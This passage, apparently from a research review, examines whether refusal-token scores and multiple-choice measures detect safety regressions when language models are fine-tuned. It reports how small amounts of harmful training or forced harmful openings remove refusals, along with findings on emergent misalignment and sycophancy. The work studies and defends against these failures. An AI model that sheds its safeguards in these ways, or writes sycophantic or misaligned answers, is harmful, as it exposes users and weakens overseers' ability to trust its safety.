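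*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses the term partial compliance for general, non-actionable information without refusal wording. A company's own fine-tuning could move a model toward partial compliance, for instance if the training examples answer students' sensitive questions with a general explanation. Incoherent output can also lower $b$, but a company would be unlikely to consider that a safety improvement. Methods such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) keep the refusal and add an explanation and safer alternatives, so $r$ should be a more useful measure for them.

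### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a trace of intermediate working before its answer, so the first token after the prompt belongs to the trace. In the excerpts that Yuan and colleagues published, o3 first describes the suspicious version of the fireworks question, then compares it with OpenAI's policy, and only then concludes that it must refuse. Its answer begins "I'm sorry". Comparing the logits of "I" and "Sure" at the start of the trace would reveal little about this outcome, because neither word is a natural way to begin describing a request.

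The obvious remedy is to take the score at the first token of the answer instead. But the probability of a refusal there depends on the trace $z$ that comes before it:

$$P(\text{refusal opening}\mid x)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid x)\,P(\text{refusal opening}\mid x,z)$$

The evaluator has to sample reasoning traces because there are far too many to sum over. Each trace may be hundreds or thousands of tokens long, so generating them uses most of the computation that a token-level score saves. Supplying an empty trace would be quick, but it would test the model in a condition that its users may never encounter. Fine-tuning can also change the reasoning. A model might still write "I'm sorry" after concluding that it must refuse, but reach that conclusion less often. A score taken after one fixed trace would miss this regression.

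### Why the first few tokens may be enough

All of these failures are possible, but they may be uncommon in practice. The main reason to think so is a hypothesis in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response and leaves the rest much as it was in the base model, the model before any safety training. If so, the safety of the full response depends almost entirely on $r$.

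Their experiments with forced openings directly estimate $a$. They made base models begin their responses to 330 harmful prompts with a given phrase and measured how often GPT-4 gave the response the maximum harmfulness score.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

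Even without safety training, these models usually continue a refusal as a refusal, presumably because that is how refusals continue in ordinary text. The safety-trained versions gave no harmful responses after these openings. These results make case A look unlikely under ordinary conditions. However, in base Llama-2, harmful responses were about seven times as common after "I apologize" as after the longer phrase, and in base Gemma they were 14 times as common, so a score based on a longer phrase predicts what follows more reliably.

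To see where safety training had changed the models, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared next-token probabilities at each position $t$ of prewritten harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_t=\sum_{v}p_t^{\text{aligned}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_t^{\text{aligned}}(v)}{p_t^{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum is over the vocabulary, and "aligned" means safety-trained. $D_t$ is zero when the two models predict identical probabilities. With only two tokens, if the aligned model gave them 90% and 10% and the base model gave them 10% and 90%, $D_t$ would be about 1.8. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

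Their explanation is that nothing in ordinary safety training rewards a model for recovering after a harmful start. People who write example answers do not start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse halfway through. When training rewards the model's own responses, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no practice at recovering.

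As a result, $b$ stays high in a model that seems safe. When Qi, Panda and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57% of the time. These forced beginnings are more clearly harmful than a typical non-refusal, but the rates suggest that the 0.50 in the invented cases is reasonable. With $a$ near zero and $b$ roughly constant, harm is about $(1-r)\,b$, so a refusal-token score should track it well.

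### Does fine-tuning also act on the first tokens?

The hypothesis is about how developers make models safe, but for a safety regression it also matters where in the response fine-tuning undoes that work. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The fine-tuned model's predictions diverged most from the original model's at the first few tokens.

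Harmless data showed a similar pattern. The harmful-response rate was 22.1% after ten steps on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, and 25.5% after more than 600 steps. Qi, Panda and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is the way the examples begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat assigned very high probability to starting a helpful answer with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples go straight to the summary. This mismatch produces large weight updates for the first tokens, and these updates may disrupt refusal openings as a side effect.

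One experiment tested the importance of the first tokens by adding a penalty during fine-tuning that kept the model's predictions close to the original ones. The penalty was strong for the first five tokens and weak afterwards. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples then gave a harmful-response rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. With a weak penalty at every position, the rate was still 86.2%, so the protection depended on the strong early penalty.

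The result for harmless data is less convincing, because warm-up, a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first ten steps, explains almost all of the improvement on Samsum. The penalty and warm-up together cut the rate from 23.4% to 3.2%. Warm-up alone cut it to 3.8%, while the penalty alone cut it only to 23.1%. This is consistent with damage from large early updates, but it does not show that the damage is confined to the first tokens.

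Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, looked for changes at all positions. They fine-tuned safety-trained Llama models on a mixture of about 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones, and compared the result with both the original model and a deliberately unsafe one:

$$\Delta D_t=D_t^{\text{safe}}-D_t^{\text{unsafe}}$$

Each term is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the reference model. A higher value means that the fine-tuned model's predictions at that position have moved away from the safe model and towards the unsafe one. The largest shifts were in the first few tokens, as the hypothesis predicts, but some middle and late tokens also shifted markedly. The example given is token 7, which is still early in a response and is where "cannot" appears in the Qwen2.5 refusals. A score for a whole refusal phrase could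 include this token, but a first-token score could not.

Ignoring the first five tokens of every training example made the model safer than ordinary fine-tuning, but worse at its training task. Li and colleagues then scored every training token and ignored the riskiest 10%, wherever they fell. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o preferred this model's responses to those of the ordinarily fine-tuned one on 87.5% of harmful prompts. Ignoring a random 10% instead gave 65.0%, and 50% would mean no difference, so choosing the riskiest tokens accounts for only part of the gain. These results support the view that the first tokens matter most, but they don't show that the later ones can be ignored. The training data was also about a fifth harmful, and the divergence does not translate directly into a change in $a$ or $b$.

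The depth of safety training also differs between models. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial examples in which a response starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. When its response was started with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the new model continued harmfully 3% to 5% of the time, compared with 42% to 57% before. The drop in $b$ from 0.50 to 0.05 in case B is about as large, though this training, unlike case B, also reinforced refusal openings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar deepening from a different method. Across three models, its measure of how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses averaged 9.0 at positions 20 to 100, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. In models with such deep safety training, $b$ can rise much further if fine-tuning damages the later part of a response, and a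 refusal-token score would not show the increase.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A refusal-token score may be an unreliable indirect measure of harm, because a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still accept it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B chat models. They examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token. At the last token of the user's request, the hidden states grouped requests by harmfulness, so harmful requests that a model went on to accept resembled harmful requests that it refused. At the last token before the response, after the markers that close the user's turn, the hidden states grouped requests by whether the model refused them, so the same accepted requests resembled harmless ones that it accepted.

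This grouping is only a correlation, so they also intervened on the model's hidden states. They gave the model a harmless request, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". The harmfulness direction is the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Pushing the hidden states in this direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions encoded the same thing, both should have changed the reply to "Certainly".

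Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 harmful examples. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the harmfulness signal barely changed. They report that the internal refusal signal was similarly stable, which argues against the explanation that fine-tuning removes refusal but leaves recognition intact. They suggest that fine-tuning mainly affects the surface style of responses.

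This is good evidence that a model with a low refusal score can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It is not evidence about $a$ or $b$, because the signal concerns the request, not the answer. A model can detect that a request is dangerous and then write either a harmful answer or a safe general one.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that signs of harmfulness in the hidden states become clearer as a harmful response gets longer. If the experimenter inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, the signs are much clearer there than at the tokens the model has just written. Evaluators might therefore learn more from hidden states at a well-chosen point than from the probabilities of the first words, but they would still need to generate or supply a response.

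## How well do refusal-token scores predict what the model writes?

A refusal-token score can fail in many ways and still be useful if the failures are rare. Researchers measure how often it fails by computing the score on a set of prompts and comparing it with the responses the model writes. The checks described here used small open-weight models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some test whether the score picks out the prompts that a model refuses. A safety regression is a change in one model, so measuring it also requires that the responses change accordingly when fine-tuning changes the score.

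### Telling refused prompts from answered ones

Researchers often summarise such a check with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one prompt at random from those the model refused and one from those it answered. The AUROC is the probability that the refused prompt has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\left(S(x_{\text{ref}})>S(x_{\text{ans}})\right)+\tfrac12\,P\left(S(x_{\text{ref}})=S(x_{\text{ans}})\right)$$

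A score that ranks every refused prompt above every answered one has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have an AUROC of about 0.5. Suppose a model refused three prompts, on which a refusal phrase had log-probabilities of −0.2, −1 and −6, and answered two, on which the phrase had log-probabilities of −3 and −9. Pairing each refused prompt with each answered one gives six pairs. Only the pair with −6 and −3 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

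In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct begins its response with "I can't" as a refusal score. To get labels, they had Llama write full responses to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and rated the responses with a second language model and human review. On a sample of 100 responses, the human and language-model ratings had a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.93. Llama refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones. On a balanced sample, the score's AUROC was 0.764, meaning that when a refused prompt was paired with an answered one, the answered prompt had the higher score almost a quarter of the time.

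Unlisted wording explains only part of this error. "I can't" covers about 88% of the labelled refusals. Even if the other 12% all ranked below every answered prompt, the AUROC would still be 0.88 as long as the covered refusals all ranked above. The remaining error must therefore come from covered refusals that scored lower than some prompts the model answered. A model that sometimes opens with "I can't" and then answers would produce such errors, but Habibi and colleagues do not break the errors down.

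*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.84 for a first-token logit gap, using 100 harmful prompts for each of four models. The AUROC for individual models ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. This range matters more than the pooled figure to a company fine-tuning one particular model, because the score might separate that model's refusals from its other responses almost perfectly or only somewhat better than chance.

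The choice of prompts also affects the AUROC. If a test set contains many harmless prompts, a score can get a high AUROC just by separating harmful requests from harmless ones, since the model answers nearly all of the harmless ones. That is much easier than predicting which harmful requests the model will refuse.

These AUROCs describe models before any further fine-tuning, and the ranking can be much worse afterwards. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, on 300 harmful coding examples. It then grouped 110 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, by the probability that the model would open with a refusal.

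| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Responses that opened with a refusal and then became harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

Higher scores went with fewer harmful responses, but only weakly. If the other 27 responses were safe, the AUROC for predicting a safe response from these three groups is about 0.57. Even where a refusal opening was almost certain, more than two thirds of the responses ended in harmful content. The forced-opening experiments of Qi, Panda and colleagues had made this failure look unlikely, and it happened in a model trained only on harmful examples. The 110 requests may also have been selected from a larger set, since the same paper uses 198 HarmBench requests elsewhere.

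### Why a good ranking is not enough

The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the prompts, so it does not change when every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its score is above zero, and its scores on four requests are 4, 3, −1 and −2. The AUROC is 1. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 2.5, the first two become 1.5 and 0.5, and the model still refuses both requests. If every score then falls by another 1, the model answers the second request and has lost half of its refusals. The AUROC is 1 throughout, and the smaller drop changed the model's behaviour although the larger one did not.

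The average score can also match the refusal rate even when the score predicts individual refusals poorly, because errors on individual prompts may cancel. In the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the probability of "I can't" averaged 63.1% over 2,500 harmful prompts, close to the 62.7% of harmful prompts that the model refused in the full set, but the AUROC was only 0.764. The agreement must be partly luck, because the phrase misses some refusals. If fine-tuning changes how the model words its refusals, the errors may no longer cancel.

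Habibi and colleagues also ran a small test of how well refusal-token scores predict what the model writes. They fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with ordinary answers. The fine-tuning was meant to strengthen refusal, whereas a safety regression weakens it. They trained two more versions after removing examples that seemed to have unintended effects, which they selected with a numerical threshold for one version and by human review for the other.

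Each version was evaluated in two ways. The first measured the average probability of "I can't" over 5,000 prompts. In the second, a language model graded continuations of up to 30 tokens for 200 of those prompts. The percentages for harmless prompts below follow from the reported precision and recall.

| Model | Harmful prompts: average probability of "I can't" | Harmful prompts: graded refusals | Harmless prompts: average probability of "I can't" | Harmless prompts: graded refusals |
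|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1% | 74% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Trained on all 200 examples | 98.3% | 97% | 29.7% | 38% |
| Some removed by threshold | 94.2% | 96% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Some removed after human review | 94.2% | 96% | 20.8% | 28% |

The two measures show the same direction for every change from the original model, but different sizes. After training on all 200 examples, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 35 points as measured by token probability and by 23 points as measured by the grader.

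That difference is large enough to change whether fine-tuning appears to improve the model. A model is correct when it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. The original scores 81.2% by token probability, and the three fine-tuned versions score 84.3%, 84.2% and 86.7%, so all three look like improvements. When the full responses are graded instead, the original scores 85.0% and the fine-tuned versions score 79.5%, 80.0% and 84.0%, so none looks like an improvement.

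One likely reason is that every refusal in the training data began "I can't provide this." Fine-tuning therefore taught the model the exact phrase that the score measures. If the original model refused in more varied ways, its score would be too low by comparison.

Chance may matter just as much, though. The grader's 74% for the original model comes from only 100 harmful prompts, while the labels for full responses to all the harmful prompts gave 62.7%. With the larger set, the original's accuracy would be about 81%, below that of the best fine-tuned version. The cut-off at 30 tokens could also make a response look like a refusal when the model would have gone on to answer. All the results come from one training run per version, so they show that the two measures can lead to opposite decisions, but not how often they do.

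### Following both measures through harmful fine-tuning

The most direct way to validate a score for regressions is to track it alongside the model's responses during training. *GradShield* did this for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on 100 harmful or 100 harmless examples. It plotted both the harmful-response rate and the logit gap between "I" and "Sure" against training steps. In all three models, the gap began to fall when the harmful-response rate began to rise. The paper describes the two as well correlated but gives no correlation coefficient.

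In another run, *GradShield* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on single examples. A harmful example lowered the gap sharply, while a harmless one left it fairly stable. This sensitivity to small amounts of harmful training is useful for a data filter, but it does not by itself establish that a drop of a given size corresponds to a given number of harmful responses.

By the end of harmful fine-tuning, token-level and full-response measurements were both close to their extremes. "Sure" had replaced "I" as the usual first token. In separate runs on the mixture of dialogue summaries and harmful examples, 96% to 99% of the same models' responses contained no refusal keyword, and GPT-4.1 rated their average harmfulness at 4.95 to 4.98 out of 5. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's figures were 4% and 1.16.

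There are two reasons to be cautious about this agreement. First, the score and the grader partly measure the same words. The tracking experiment counts a response as harmful if it contains no refusal keyword, and the keywords include "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm sorry". A model that stops beginning its responses with "I" will usually stop using these phrases too. Second, the tracking plot does not include the GPT-4.1 ratings, which confirm that the responses were harmful at the end of training.

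The other difficulty is that the change was large and fast, taking no more than about 25 training steps in any of the models. Any two measures that cross their full range in the same short period will appear to move together. A company that trains on ordinary data is more likely to need a score that can distinguish a 3-point regression from a 10-point one.

*GradShield* produced a milder regression when it replaced the 100 harmful question-and-answer examples with 100 conversations from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful output. The share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses without a refusal keyword rose only from 4% to 16%, and the average harmfulness rating rose from 1.16 to 1.31. The paper does not report a logit gap for this model, which would have been more informative than another one for a model that had lost nearly all its refusals.

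### When the score falls and recovers

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* tested five models before harmful fine-tuning, after it, and after the same fine-tuning with a defence. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Each model was fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples from general domains. The defence added two terms to the training objective, both computed on eight fixed harmful prompts. One term kept the model's first-token predictions close to the original model's, and the other trained it to produce a complete refusal.

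The refusal-token score was the summed probability of 22 refusal openings, averaged over 48 harmful programming requests. The full-response evaluation used 591 other harmful programming requests from three benchmarks. A language model graded each response three times on a scale of 1 to 5, and a response counted as harmful if its median grade was at least 3.

| State of the model | Refusal-opening probability, range across five models | Harmful responses, average of five models | Refusal-opening probability, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Harmful responses, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
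|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 to 0.92 | 52.0% | 0.86 | 21.5% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 0.03 to 0.07 | 95.1% | 0.05 | 95.8% |
| Fine-tuned with the defence | 0.34 to 0.77 | 23.1% | 0.59 | 14.6% |

For fine-tuning without the defence, the refusal-token score correctly predicted harmful responses in all five models. Refusal openings almost disappeared, and each model gave harmful responses to more than 90% of the requests.

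For the defended models, however, the refusal-token scores and the graded responses disagreed. The defence recovered between 63% and 83% of the lost refusal-opening probability, which left every model below its original level. An evaluator with only this score would conclude that each defended model was less safe than the original. But on average, 23% of the defended models' graded responses were harmful, compared with 52% for the originals. The defended models had a lower harmful-response rate in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and a rate at most 2 percentage points higher in the other two.

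The score and the responses come from different prompts, which could explain some of this disagreement. The difference in prompts probably doesn't explain all of it, because the average harmful-response rate for Llama-3.2-3B fell from 65.7% in the original model to 10.2% in the defended one. The defence trained the model on a complete refusal sentence, which probably made it more likely to finish a refusal once it had started one. A score based only on the opening of a response would not measure that improvement.

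The grading counts unusable responses as harmless, so incoherent output could also explain the result. But the defended models were not generally incoherent, since they solved 48.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 42.0% for the original models.

The undefended models complied with nearly all harmful requests, yet they fully refused 59% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 4% for the original models. These prompts are harmless but superficially resemble harmful requests. The paper doesn't explain this puzzling result, so its account of how harmful fine-tuning affected refusal is incomplete.

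### What happens when training protects only the first token

The same paper tests more directly how much the first token matters by training versions of the models with parts of the defence removed. If a model's first-token predictions determined its safety, protecting those predictions alone should keep it safe.

| Parts of the defence in use | Harmful responses, average of five models |
|---|---|
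| First-token predictions kept close to the original's | 71.9% |
| The same, plus training on the first token of a refusal | 61.7% |
| Training on a complete refusal only | 43.3% |
| First-token predictions kept close, plus training on a complete refusal | 23.1% |

Training on the whole refusal reduced harmful responses much more than protecting only its beginning. The difference was largest for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where an average of 79.2% of responses were harmful when training covered only the first token of the refusal, compared with 14.6% when it covered all of it. Increasing the weight on the first-token term did not reliably reduce harmful responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, with only that term in use, the average fell from 76.7% to 47.2% when the weight was increased, then rose to 92.4% when it was increased further.

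The defence acted on eight prompts, and its effect on the first token may not have carried over to the test requests, so the harmful test responses may not have begun with refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* does not report refusal-opening probabilities for the partial defences, so we cannot tell how many of the failures a first-token score would have detected.

There is better evidence that lowering the probability of refusal openings leads to harmful responses. Altering the activations in one layer of the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to suppress refusal openings raised the harmful-response rate on 30 requests from about 10% to 63%. This intervention may have changed more than the opening, but the result fits those for undefended fine-tuning.

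The training data also affected whether the score revealed the regression. After Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained on general harmful examples, its refusal-opening probability was 0.05. After the same model trained on harmful coding examples, the probability was above 0.6 for 100 of the 110 HarmBench requests in the earlier table, yet at least 83 of the 110 responses became harmful. A collapse in the score is therefore good evidence that a model has become less safe, but a high score after fine-tuning is not good evidence that it has stayed safe.

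### A large change in probability with no refusal

Scores based on log-probabilities can also change enormously in a range where the model's behaviour does not. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the log-probability of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." after each prompt in 658 pairs. The average was −24.5 for one prompt in the pair and −8.4 for the other, a difference of 16.1. Their keyword detector found no refusals in the responses to the higher-scoring prompts.

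The numbers are compatible because a sentence can become much more probable and still be unlikely. The increase of 16.1 in log-probability made the sentence about ten million times as probable, but a log-probability of −8.4 is still a probability of only about 1 in 4,300, so the model would hardly ever write it. Shorter openings also became more probable but stayed unlikely. The log-probability of "I can't" rose by 16.4 on average, to −5.9, a probability of about 0.3%.

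The experimenters chose these 658 pairs because they detected no refusal to the higher-scoring prompt, so the lack of refusals is not a finding in itself. The comparison does not measure a safety regression, because it compares two prompts given to the same model before any fine-tuning. It also cannot show how often a large change in the score leaves the responses unaffected.

The scale of a refusal-token score affects which requests dominate the average. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of a refusal phrase from −8 to −24 on one request and from −0.1 to −2 on another. The average falls by about 9, nearly all of it from the first request, where the model was very unlikely to use the phrase even before fine-tuning. On the second, the probability of the phrase drops from 90% to 14%, a change that users would notice. Averaging probabilities instead would give the second request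 most of the weight. But probabilities near 0 or 1 barely move, so the average would lose some of the early warning that makes token-level scores attractive.

### The comparison that is missing

None of the papers cited here compares a refusal-token score with graded complete responses across many separately fine-tuned checkpoints. *GradShield* follows a few training runs, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* compares three states of five models, and Habibi and colleagues compare one model with three fine-tuned versions of it. The regressions in the first two papers are mostly very large, and the training in the third strengthened refusal.

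A proper comparison would use the same prompts to measure the change in each checkpoint's average score and the change in its harmful-response rate. The correlation between these changes across checkpoints would show how well the score tracks regressions. A company would also want to know how often the two measures lead to the same decision. For example, if it rejects checkpoints whose harmful-response rate rises by more than 5 percentage points, it needs to know what share of them would have passed based on the score.

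Researchers could test this with little extra work. Vishnubhotla and colleagues have already graded complete responses from 400 checkpoints of models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. A model computes first-token logits whenever it generates a response, so a similar experiment would only need to save them.

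## Do multiple-choice and fixed-answer tests find the same regressions as free writing?

In multiple-choice and fixed-answer tests, the evaluator supplies the possible answers and so doesn't have to guess how a response will begin. An evaluator who uses these tests to find regressions assumes that the model's preference among the supplied answers matches what it writes on its own.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on six instruction-tuned models: the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They recorded two answers to each question. The first was the option letter with the highest first-token probability. For the second, the model wrote a reply under greedy decoding, and a trained classifier extracted its choice or labeled the reply a refusal.

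On 414 opinion-poll questions about public issues, Llama-2-7B-Chat's option letter and written answer disagreed up to 66.2% of the time. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figure was as low as 13.3%. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, since Llama-2-7B-Chat declined to answer as many as 51.4% of the questions. But considerable disagreement remained when the model did answer, and instructing the models to start with a single letter did not remove it.

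The models also disagreed with themselves on MMLU, where most questions are uncontroversial.

| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy, written answers | Accuracy, first-token letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
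| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Llama-2-7B-Chat's first-token and written answers disagreed on half the questions, but their accuracies differed by only 6 points, so many of the disagreements cancelled in the average. They could not cancel in the MMLU subject moral scenarios, because the model refused every question in its written answers while the first-token method still gave it an accuracy score.

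Mismatches like these can make a model appear to have changed when it has not. If fine-tuning taught Llama-2-7B-Chat only to reply with a bare letter, its first-token accuracy could rise from 34.9% towards 41.0% with no change in the accuracy of its written answers.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, then examined how both kinds of answer respond to small changes in the question, such as typos, swapped words and reordered options. They measured consistency by entropy:

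$$H=-\sum_i P(A_i)\log_2 P(A_i)$$

Here $P(A_i)$ is the share of runs that gave answer $A_i$. Entropy is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if two answers each appear half the time. With reordered options, Llama-2-7B-Chat's entropy was 1.04 for first-token letters and 0.68 for written answers. The figures were 0.87 and 0.56 for Gemma-7B, whose letters and written answers differed most often (56.8%), and both were 0.52 for Mistral-7B, where they differed least often (10.2%). Using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning avoids some of this instability, but rewording the test might change the measured regression.

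### When the options are not what the model is about to write

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two ways first-token readings go wrong. The model may begin with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a letter that is not its answer, as in "A possible answer could be C".

A score normalised over the options hides the first failure. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, recommend checking the option mass, the total probability of the options' distinct first tokens $T$ in the actual prompt $c$:

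$$\mu(c)=\sum_{t\in T}p(t\mid c)$$

Their example is a forecasting task, not a safety test. The prompt quotes a multiple-choice question and asks the model how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with five numbers to choose from. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question itself. The median total probability of the five numbers was about $10^{-15}$. The scoring formula still returned a forecast every time, but across three Qwen3 models the forecasts' AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. Starting the reply with a phrase that leads to a number raised the AUROC to 0.62.

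A score can still be useful when the option mass is low. Guo, Zhang and colleagues also tested a confidence measure that compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". Both words had almost no probability, but their relative probabilities still predicted whether the model's answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on a trivia test. An evaluator can therefore treat low mass as a warning and check the score against written answers. If the mass changes greatly during fine-tuning, a change in the normalised score may reflect a new reply format instead of a new preference.

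### Three fine-tuned models measured both ways

Fixed-answer preference is the length-normalised log-probability of an unsafe answer minus that of a safe one. It scores whole answers, so it doesn't depend on the model starting its response with an option letter. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), most studies of emergent misalignment instead have a language model grade free-form responses. Haseeb and Tahir used both methods in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations.

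Their prewritten answers covered 69 prompts, which they split into 50 for finding relevant parts of the network, 10 for validation and 9 for testing. The table gives the change in preference from the original model for the first two groups, and the preference itself for the test prompts.

| Measurement | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in fixed-answer preference, 50 discovery pairs | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
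| Change in fixed-answer preference, 10 validation pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Misaligned free responses, 168 other prompts | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Fixed-answer preference, 9 test prompts | −0.009 | 0.013 | −0.022 |
| Misaligned free responses, same 9 prompts | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |

All three models moved towards the misaligned answers, and each model's preference for them rose on nine of the ten validation pairs. The score worked as a sign that harmful fine-tuning had changed the models, but it was much less informative about how misaligned each had become. The finance model's rate of misaligned responses was nearly 8 points higher than the medical model's, but its average shift on the validation pairs was only 0.006 larger.

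That comparison is limited because the fixed answers and the free responses are for different prompts. The finance model might have shown a larger shift on fixed answers to the 168 prompts too.

The nine test prompts remove this problem. The models' average preferences on them were almost zero, yet 39% to 51% of their responses were misaligned. Among the coherent responses alone, the misaligned shares were about 51%, 62% and 53%.

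A margin near zero is compatible with frequent misaligned writing because the two measurements cover different sets of answers. The chance of a misaligned response is a sum over the whole set $\mathcal{M}$ of misaligned answers the model might write:

$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid x)=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{M}}P(y\mid x)$$

The margin compares one member of $\mathcal{M}$ with one aligned answer. Suppose a toy model can write ten answers of equal length, each with a probability of 10%. If four of them are misaligned, the model writes a misaligned answer 40% of the time. If only one is misaligned, the rate is 10%. The margin between any two answers is zero in both cases.

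Zero means only that the two chosen answers have the same average log-probability per token, so it is not a safety threshold. It also doesn't mean that fine-tuning had no effect, because the original model may have strongly preferred the aligned answers. Haseeb and Tahir do not report the original model's preference on the nine test prompts, so the changes there are unknown.

The averages also hide large differences between prompts. The margins on individual prompts ranged from −0.38 to 0.62, and one prompt had margins of at least 0.50 in all three models. Without that prompt, the three averages would fall to between about −0.06 and −0.09. With nine prompts, one unusual pair of answers can decide whether the average is positive or negative.

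Another part of the experiment is more favourable to the fixed-answer score. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of selected attention heads, small components of the network, with the original model's output. Replacing five heads in each model reduced misaligned responses on the nine prompts by 16 points for the medical model, 38 for finance and 31 for sports. Replacing only the three heads common to all three selections lowered the fixed-answer preference by 0.057, 0.120 and 0.100, respectively. Both reductions were largest for finance and smallest for medical, so changes in the preference may follow changes in writing better than its absolute level does. However, the two interventions replaced different sets of heads, and three models are too few to establish a correlation.

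The source of the prewritten answers limits all of these results. The medical model wrote both the aligned and the misaligned answer in every pair, and the researchers then selected the pairs. The style of the answers may therefore suit that model better than the other two. The experiment also used one small base model, with one training run per dataset, so another run might have produced a different gap between the finance and medical models.

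### The same questions in two formats

More recent models score differently in the two formats even when the items are the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested five models on 220 matched items, once as multiple-choice questions and once with the options removed. Written answers scored 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 4.8 points higher on BBQ, a test of social bias. They scored 9.2 points lower on MMLU, as expected if recognising a correct fact is easier than recalling it.

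The largest difference was for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The table gives the share of responses that were not sycophantic.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 points |
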